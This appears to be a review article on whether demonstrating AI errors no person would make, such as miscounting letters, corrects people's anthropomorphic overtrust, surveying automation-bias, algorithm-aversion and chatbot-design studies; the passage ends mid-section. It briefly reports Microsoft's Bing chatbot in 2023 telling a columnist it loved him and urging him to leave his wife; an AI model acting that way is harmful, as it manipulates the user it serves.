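# Do demonstrations of non-humanlike AI failures correct anthropomorphic overtrust?

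## What overtrust is, and which AI failures are unlike human ones

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do well at tasks people find hard while doing badly at tasks people find easy, a pattern called jagged performance. In March 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam. Well into 2024, OpenAI's models still often answered "two" when users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Anyone who can pass the bar exam can count the letters in a word. The models made this mistake because they process text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long, rather than letter by letter. Later models count the letters correctly.

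Errors like this matter because people tend to judge an AI system as they would judge a person. In people, abilities go together, so someone who can argue a legal case can also spell. People who expect the same of a machine, a habit known as human projection, may overtrust it, meaning they trust it more than its performance on the task warrants. A common remedy is the failure demonstration, in which someone shows the public, a class or a group of users an error that no comparable person would make, hoping they will stop treating the system as a person. The question is whether people who see such an error then use the system more accurately, just use it less, or use it as before.

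### Trust, reliance and calibration

Psychologists and engineers studied overtrust in cockpits and factories long before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person actually does with the machine. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. So a person who reports less trust after seeing a failure may not have changed how they use the system, and a study that relies only on a questionnaire doesn't answer the more important question of whether they did.

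Reliance can go wrong in two directions, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse, or overreliance, is following the machine when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse, or underreliance, is rejecting the machine when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms. When a danger is rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate system will be false, and operators learn to ignore them all, including the true ones.

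Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment or to the whole system. Specificity matters most when a system's performance is uneven across tasks. No single level of trust could suit both legal arguments and letter counting, so trust has to be calibrated case by case.

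Calibration depends on which of an AI system's answers a user trusts, not just on how many. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while a user working alone would get 60% right on any subset of them. A user who always follows the system scores 80. A second user sees a failure demonstration and then rejects half the system's answers at random. The 50 answers this user keeps include 40 correct ones, and working alone on the other 50 adds 30 more, for a total of 70. A third user sees the same demonstration but rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the 80 right ones. This user gets 75 correct answers from the system and about 9 from working alone on the 15 rejected questions, for a total of 84.

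| User | Answers rejected | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Rejects selectively | 15 | 10 | 5 | 84 |

Both of the warier users catch ten errors, but one also rejects 40 correct answers, while the selective user rejects only 5. Both would probably report lower trust on a questionnaire, but only the selective user is better calibrated. On average, this user gains 0.6 of a correct answer by rejecting a wrong answer and loses 0.4 by rejecting a right one. Rejecting answers therefore improves the user's results only when more than 40% of the rejected answers are wrong, which is twice the system's overall error rate. A demonstration that leaves people vaguely suspicious will not get them above that threshold, because they need some idea of where the system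 fails.

The calculation assumes that the user does no better on the questions the system gets wrong. That is too pessimistic for absurd failures, since anyone can count the r's in "strawberry". But a user who glances at the answer would catch that error without any warning. Helping a lawyer pick out a bad citation is harder, and seeing the miscount doesn't tell the lawyer which citations are bad.

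### Where anthropomorphism comes from

The remedy assumes that people overtrust AI because they see it as humanlike. In a well-known psychological account, *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that anthropomorphism depends on three things. The first is elicited agent knowledge, which means that people know most about other people and apply that knowledge to whatever seems to fit it. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and predict what something will do. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company, which should make people who lack social connection anthropomorphise more.

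A chatbot plausibly engages all of these, because it uses language, its workings are obscure, and it is available for conversation at any hour. A failure demonstration works mainly on the knowledge, by supplying a fact that does not fit the picture of a person. It does nothing about loneliness. It may even increase anthropomorphism through the wish to explain, because people want to make sense of baffling behavior, and human explanations (it was confused, it was careless) come to mind most easily. That is an inference from the theory, which predates modern chatbots by many years.

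Language is a particularly strong cue for anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users read understanding into its rather superficial replies. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They warn that people may still respond to a program as if it had a mind, even when they know it is a program.

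In an older line of research, belief hardly matters to how people treat computers. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it. Participants stereotyped computers by gender and were polite to them. In the politeness experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated the tutor, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine gave it better marks, as people do when an interviewer asks about himself. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain such results, because the participants behaved as if the computer had feelings without believing that it did.

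The finding did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original. The original ratings were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, while in the repeat both were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, but acknowledges that participants used to cloud services may have assumed the second computer would pass their answers to the first, and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* applies the novelty explanation to chatbots, arguing that the effect should hold for them because they are still emerging.

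The effect of failure demonstrations may depend on whether overtrust rests on a belief or a habit. If it rests on a belief, such as "it understands what I am asking", a strange error is evidence against that belief and could change it. If it rests on a habit that people do not notice and would deny, they can accept everything the demonstration shows and still overtrust the system. Technical knowledge does not obviously prevent the habit either. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) measured how often computer scientists' abstracts contain a sentence that treats a system as a "he" or "she" more than an "it", based on a language model's estimate of which pronoun fits. Among papers on large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures only wording, and researchers who write that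 a model "knows" something may not mean it literally.

Some overreliance may have little to do with thinking of the machine as humanlike. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of people who monitor automated systems and attributed much of their overreliance to attention. Operators doing several tasks at once stop checking the automated one. Experts do this as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to act on a decision aid's wrong advice or to miss what it misses. If a busy office worker accepts a chatbot's summary because their attention is on other tasks, changing their view of the chatbot's mind would not remove the cause.

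### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on what people do after watching a machine err. In the first experiment, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast real students' class percentiles. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus over ten more students.

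Across the experiments that used this task, human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model, yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, against 3.0 among those who had seen nothing. Watching their own forecasts miss did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Over five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, but the group still chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model win, the difference remained statistically reliable in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still beats the alternative, is called algorithm aversion.

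This result is discouraging for anyone planning a failure demonstration, but it applies here only in part. The model's errors were ordinary rather than bizarre. It misjudged students by about 23 percentiles on average, which was less than the humans did. Participants also had to make a single choice for all ten rounds, so they could not use the model for some students and overrule it for others. The study could therefore measure whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it became better calibrated.

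People who have not seen an algorithm fail often lean towards it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance from their first guess:

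weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first estimated 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from other people. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. It weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

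The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the aversion experiments, too, people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, and that later writers have wrongly cited the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Together, the findings suggest that people are often willing to use an algorithm at first, then trust it less after seeing it err. This loss of trust is not universal. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred the advice of an "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes.

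People also show little default preference for or against AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the subject and with what the researchers called the system. According to MIT Sloan's (2025) summary of *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. Failure demonstrations are meant to change how capable people think AI is.

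### Kinds of non-humanlike failure

A non-humanlike failure is an error that a person of similar apparent ability would almost never make. A four-year-old may miscount the r's in "strawberry", but the same error is strange in an AI that can pass a law exam, because a person who could pass one would almost never make it. Many AI errors don't meet this definition, since people also misjudge students, misremember dates and get long sums wrong.

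The AI errors that are unlike human ones fall into roughly three kinds. One is failure on a task that people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word. Such a failure is evidence against the assumption that abilities that go together in people also go together in machines.

Other failures come from sensitivity to changes that people ignore. A typing error that a reader barely notices can break a word into different tokens, and Ibrahim and Cheng mention this sensitivity to spelling as a known weakness of models that read text as tokens. The extreme case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Such failures are evidence against the assumption that the system responds to the same features of a picture or a sentence as a person does. They can occur during a task that the system otherwise performs well, so they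 are harder to plan around than a weakness at counting letters.

Bizarre conduct is the least dependable of the three kinds of failure for correcting anthropomorphism. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released as a search assistant, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. No human librarian would do this, but the conduct is odd only for the role, since love and jealousy are human emotions. Someone who reads the transcript may conclude that the program is nothing like a person, or that there is a troubled person inside it.

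### From the failure to the user

People can learn of a failure by being told about it, being shown it or running into it in their own work. Lee and See note that trust forms partly from indirect experience, such as reputation and gossip, and that the effect of such experience depends on whether people can connect somebody else's situation with their own. A bare warning such as "Chatbots make mistakes" gives a nurse or an accountant very little to connect with their own work.

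Showing people an error is more vivid than telling them about it, but whoever shows it has usually picked it. An audience that sees only the strawberry miscount learns that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. Participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues could judge this better because they saw a random sample of forecasts, both accurate and inaccurate. People who use a system themselves encounter errors at roughly their natural rate, among its successes and on tasks they care about. However, those errors may harm them, and they learn only from the ones they notice.

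People can respond to a failure in three broad ways, however they learn of it. They may become better calibrated, like the selective user who scored 84. They may lose trust in general, like the user who rejected answers at random and scored 70. Or they may dismiss the failure and carry on as before, reasoning that it was a trick question, that the company must have fixed it, or that nobody uses a chatbot to count letters. Dismissal is sometimes reasonable, because companies do fix particular errors and a lawyer who never needs letters counted loses nothing by ignoring this one. It is a mistake when the same weakness would affect the lawyer's own work.

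To distinguish better calibration from a general loss of trust, researchers have to observe how people respond to both right and wrong AI answers after the demonstration. A user who rejected every answer would seem perfectly calibrated on a test with only wrong answers, but scores 60 in the 100-question example.

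## Are humanlike systems trusted more? An experiment in ten countries

People who use strange errors to correct overtrust usually assume that users trust a chatbot too much because it seems human. Older research partly supports this assumption. *Talking body*, a study of voices and bodies in artificial agents, cites a meta-analysis of 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants, in which humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on perceived trust. A second meta-analysis, of 108 samples and about 11,000 people, found a positive effect for robots, chatbots and other service agents. Recent experiments are less consistent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers four experiments that varied humanlike features, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions.

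The assumption holds only if humanlike features, such as a name or a chatty tone, lead people to anthropomorphise a system, and anthropomorphism then leads them to trust it more. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* distinguishes humanlikeness, which is a property of the system's cues, from anthropomorphism, which is an inference the user makes. A design can prompt that inference without increasing trust.

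### What makes a chatbot seem human

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, with 3,500 people, that tested both steps. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted about everyday topics such as food with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in their own language, for about four minutes. This study was not strictly an experiment, because everyone used the same chatbot. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions forbade it to pretend otherwise.

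Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% rated it intelligent and 75% rated it conscious. On a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, the average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, even though three-quarters of people agreed that the chatbot was conscious when a questionnaire used the word. The percentages are rough, since a language model sorted the answers and the two people who checked a sample often disagreed. But sorting errors probably don't explain the gap between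 32% and 0.5%.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct anthropomorphism by showing people a strange error. Someone who learns that a chatbot cannot count the letters in "strawberry" will find that its conversation flows as smoothly and its replies come as quickly as before.

### Humanlike design and trust

The second study was an experiment with 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built four versions of the chatbot by varying its design and its sociability. The humanlike versions had a local first name (Alex in English) and a picture of a person, wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machinelike versions had a picture of a robot and replied quickly in a neutral, uniform style. Within each design, the sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up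 questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other stuck mainly to facts and the task.

On the five-point scale, people rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2 points. The features, alone or together, didn't significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

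To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. People engaged more with the most humanlike version, sending about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages. Part of that may be reciprocity, because that version also wrote more.

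The most humanlike version scored significantly higher on humanlikeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper's abstract reports that anthropomorphism rose "across all sampled countries". Much as critics of humanlike design fear, it led Brazilians to engage more, report more trust and be readier to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants who got the humanlike design without the sociability reported less trust and less desire to use the chatbot again.

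These national differences are only suggestive. With about 100 people per version in each country, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect.

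The overall result on trust is much firmer, but it does not measure overreliance, because nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to follow a right or a wrong answer. Participants sent points to a chatbot, which was a bet on its generosity, and the researchers had told them that it wanted to maximise its own points. Believing what a chatbot says about a drug or a contract is a different kind of trust. The questionnaire did ask whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, and stated trust did not rise overall either.

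Every version also ran on the same fluent model. The experiment shows that a name, emojis and a warm manner add little trust to a chatbot that already writes like a person. It cannot show how much trust the fluent writing itself creates, and fluency is what writers on the ELIZA effect worry about most. (The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots and would be glad to learn that humanlike design is harmless, though they have published their data.)

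### Belief in a mind and belief in competence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that trust did not change because the humanlike versions did not seem more competent. Two other studies with complementary strengths support this explanation.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and remembering, and ten related to feeling, such as fear and hope.

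People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among those who saw no feeling in it, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher on the 100-point scale took its advice about three percentage points more often. People who saw more feeling in it took its advice somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that users may regard an emotional adviser as volatile or biased, at least on factual questions.

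Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often, and if anything took it slightly less. A survey alone would have supported the common worry that anthropomorphism leads people to trust AI too much.

All of this evidence is correlational. Colombatto and colleagues did not change anyone's view of ChatGPT, so people who were already inclined to rely on it may have rated it intelligent for that reason. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment. The researchers instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of particular traits, and 115 people, mostly students aged about 20, had 18 exchanges each with it. The versions differed in warmth and competence for one group, and in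 cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) for the other. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales.

| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in humanlikeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no reliable change | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | no reliable change |

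The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no reliable effect on how humanlike it seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more. People who discussed relationships or healthy living also found the chatbot more humanlike than people who discussed biology or history, but did not trust it more.

Warmth did raise both ratings, which partly supports the usual assumption. But nearly all of its effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels, so people may have distrusted a cold chatbot rather than placed extra trust in a warm one. That would also fit the ten-country study, whose plain version was businesslike rather than cold.

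Kadambi and colleagues measured only what people said about trust, not whether they followed the chatbot. It is also reasonable to distrust a chatbot whose makers have told it to be incompetent. The results show that people respond strongly to signs of competence, but not whether they can tell real competence from a confident, coherent manner. Overtrust would come from mistaking that manner for competence.

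Some evidence suggests that people follow humanlike systems less. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In a trivia task, the more humanlike participants rated an AI agent, the less often they changed their answers to match it. When the task was a moral judgement, such as what to do about an undercharged restaurant bill, participants liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni thinks this is because people see machines as more objective than humans, which would also help explain the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found. If this is right, a demonstration that persuades people an AI is just a machine could make them rely on it more.

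### Does humanlikeness protect trust after an error?

A humanlike system might still cause trouble later if people forgive its mistakes as they would a colleague's. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less the more humanlike the adviser was, especially under greater uncertainty, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. When the advisers also made humanlike efforts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

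This would make failure demonstrations less effective, because the people most inclined to see AI as humanlike would be the least moved by its errors. Demonstrations could lose more of their effect when a chatbot corrects itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own factual error but lost credibility when the correction came from elsewhere. Someone who points out a chatbot's absurd mistake and gets a graceful correction may therefore still think well of it.

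But trust resilience has not been easy to reproduce. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) had 60 people guess the meaning of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined somewhat differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence of resilience for any of them. With such a small sample, they could have missed a modest effect.

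Two members of the original team, Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger, took part in a later study whose results suggest the opposite. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. With half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". With the other half, it stayed still and gave none of these signals. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script in both conditions.

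In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three interactions with the robot in a session of about two and a half hours. The interactions began with small talk. The man then chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the robot argued with his choices. It behaved sensibly in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its suggestions. The researchers recorded brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust, and counted how often the men changed a choice to match the robot's suggestion.

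humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the robot's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after the errors. Stated trust fell sharply for both robots. When the expressive robot erred, activity rose in brain areas that people use to detect broken norms and to work out what others intend. The men with more oxytocin also trusted that robot less and took its advice less. The still robot's errors did not produce this pattern, which the researchers interpreted as the kind of suspicion people feel when somebody behaves badly.

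It is less clear whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in it fell faster and more dramatically. The researchers' own article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It says that errors reduced trust and influence with both robots, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The analysis linking brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behavior was exploratory. The errors came last in every main session, when the men may have been tired, although a further check with the order varied gave small support for the same pattern. With 50 young men and one kind of robot, the study gives reason to doubt that a friendly manner protects trust in a machine when it makes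 mistakes, but only weak evidence that friendliness makes the loss of trust greater.

Both findings may be right, because the errors were so different. The advisers in de Visser and colleagues' study gave worse and worse advice, and people know that a human adviser can be wrong. Pepper was rude and argued nonsense, which people resent in anyone who seems to be a social partner. Both studies used errors that people also make, since people often interrupt each other and argue badly. So neither study shows whether an error no person would make would seem like a betrayal or a glitch when it came from a humanlike system.

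### What a demonstration would have to change

A failure demonstration would most obviously target the belief that the system has a mind. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested how much that belief affects people's reliance on the system in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 604 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Participants then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared.

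The companion video made people attribute more thoughts and feelings to language models but did not make them rely on Theta more. They agreed with 77% of its answers, compared with 76% among people who had seen no video. The experiment measured actual reliance, and its results suggest that a demonstration could change what people believe about a chatbot's mind while leaving their use of it about the same.

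Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving there was banned. Everyone was warier of these answers, but people who had watched the machine video were warier still, and agreed with only 57% of them. Their caution could not make them more accurate in this experiment, because Chen and colleagues had made the contradictory answers right as often as the consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, an answer that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so noticing the contradiction would help. The video did not change how much mind people saw in the models, so a weaker belief in a mind does not explain why they paid closer attention.

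Belief in competence looks like a better target because it had the strongest link with advice-taking in one study and the largest effect on stated trust in the other. A strange failure is also evidence about competence, but it will improve calibration only if it changes what people expect of the system on the tasks they give it.

Some reliance may not depend on either belief. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two experiments made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from robots. The robots said at the start that they could make mistakes, and their recommendations were random, yet participants often reversed their own decisions when a robot's advice contradicted them. A more humanlike manner raised trust only modestly. Colombatto and colleagues found no decline in advice-taking over time. Participants took the advice 57% of the time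 in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20, even though more than a third of it was wrong.

Following advice in these conditions can be reasonable. In the population quiz, the advice was about as accurate as the participants' own answers, so taking it didn't make them less accurate on average. But nobody told them which answers were wrong, and they had little chance of working it out. People who accept that the machine can err and still follow it need a sign, when they are deciding, that a particular answer should be checked, rather than more proof that the machine errs.

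## Failures seen at first hand: control-room trainees and an emergency robot

Years before ChatGPT, researchers tested what people do after seeing a machine fail at the job they need it for. In Berlin, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft cabin with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They learned from the failures, but only about the part of the aid that had failed. At Georgia Tech, a robot led volunteers to a meeting room, taking some of them to the wrong room first. When a fire alarm went off a few minutes later, the volunteers followed the robot, including those it had taken to the wrong room.

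### An unreliable aid in a simulated spacecraft

In the Berlin simulation, five subsystems keep a cabin's air breathable. Occasionally a valve, sensor or other part breaks. When an aid called AFIRA detects a fault, it raises an alarm, then displays a diagnosis and the steps for a repair. Operators can check AFIRA's work by clicking to see the tank levels and flow rates. But each reading disappears after ten seconds, and the operators have two other tasks, so it is tempting to rely on AFIRA without checking.

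Psychologists call this failure to check "complacency." It can lead to both forms of automation bias: omission errors, in which the operator misses what the aid missed, and commission errors, in which the operator follows the aid's wrong advice. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract makes an omission error by overlooking a risk the chatbot left out, and a commission error by acting on one it got wrong.

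Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. In the first session, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session they practised with AFIRA, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half received only this warning. The other half also saw AFIRA raise no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

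| Measure | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that AFIRA missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were so small that 80% and 18% probably mean eight trainees out of ten and two out of eleven, but the gap is still too wide to attribute to chance. Most trainees who had experienced two missed alarms in practice were prepared for another, while most who had only been warned were not. The warned trainees caught up after they experienced a missed alarm themselves. Later studies of lessons about chatbots compare telling people about failures with showing them.

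Trainees who had learned not to rely on AFIRA's alarms still accepted its diagnoses as readily as the other trainees did. About three-quarters of each group followed the one that was wrong.

### Why the lesson stayed with one function

The same laboratory had already run the reverse experiment in 2006, when Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues concluded that operators can trust some functions of a device more than others, which is the specificity that Lee and See described.

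They consider this desirable, and it was, given what the trainees had seen. AFIRA had missed two of the ten faults during practice, but every diagnosis it gave had been right. The trainees drew a sensible conclusion from that record, but it misled them at the fourteenth fault because they had seen nothing that could have warned them.

The trainees may also have learned a routine rather than changed their minds. Monitoring a system that has raised no alarm and checking a diagnosis are separate actions done at different times, and practice with missed alarms trains only the monitoring. The researchers recorded what the trainees clicked but not what they thought of AFIRA, so they could not tell whether beliefs or only habits had changed. Distrust is also not always limited to the function that failed. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from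 one function of a system to another, and the Bahner study, with 23 trainees, could have missed a modest spread.

A larger experiment shows that the effect of one failure can last through several correct diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar aid and warned them all to check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Of those who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

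The researchers also tracked trust and checking over the longer sessions. Stated trust fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly rose again as the aid kept getting things right, but the effect on checking did not fade in the same way. Students who had met the early failure later opened 97% of the relevant readings, against 92% among the others, and took no longer to do so. A trust questionnaire at the end would not have shown most of this benefit. The result is close to what people who demonstrate failures hope for, because the students could become careful without becoming underreliant. Someone who checks a diagnosis can still accept it when it is right.

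*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results seem to conflict with that conclusion, but the two are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students in the 2010 experiment followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had encountered a wrong diagnosis before.

Some of the remaining errors also have little to do with trust. Eleven students in all followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five could not correctly report afterwards what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and the finding supports the review's emphasis on attention. More proof that the aid can fail would do little to help someone who already checks it but doesn't take in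 the readings.

### A robot that had just lost its way

In the Georgia Tech experiment, seeing a robot fail had no visible effect on whether people followed it in an emergency. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 people follow a robot to a room and then staged a fire. The robot had navigated badly on the way to the room for half of them. All 26 followed it during the staged fire.

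Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher steered a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, the robot led the volunteer into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The volunteer then closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the alarm sounded and the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing there, lit in red. It pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had entered through.

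The researchers tested other failures on the remaining 16 or so of the 42 volunteers. In one test, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the fire. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in, although that was the safe choice. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some headed for the dark room, which was blocked by furniture. The groups are too small to give reliable rates.

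### The same test on a screen

The group's online experiments had very different results. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) analysed the choices of 319 people in a simulated office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour through another room. Text then announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Most of the people who ignored the robot followed the sign.

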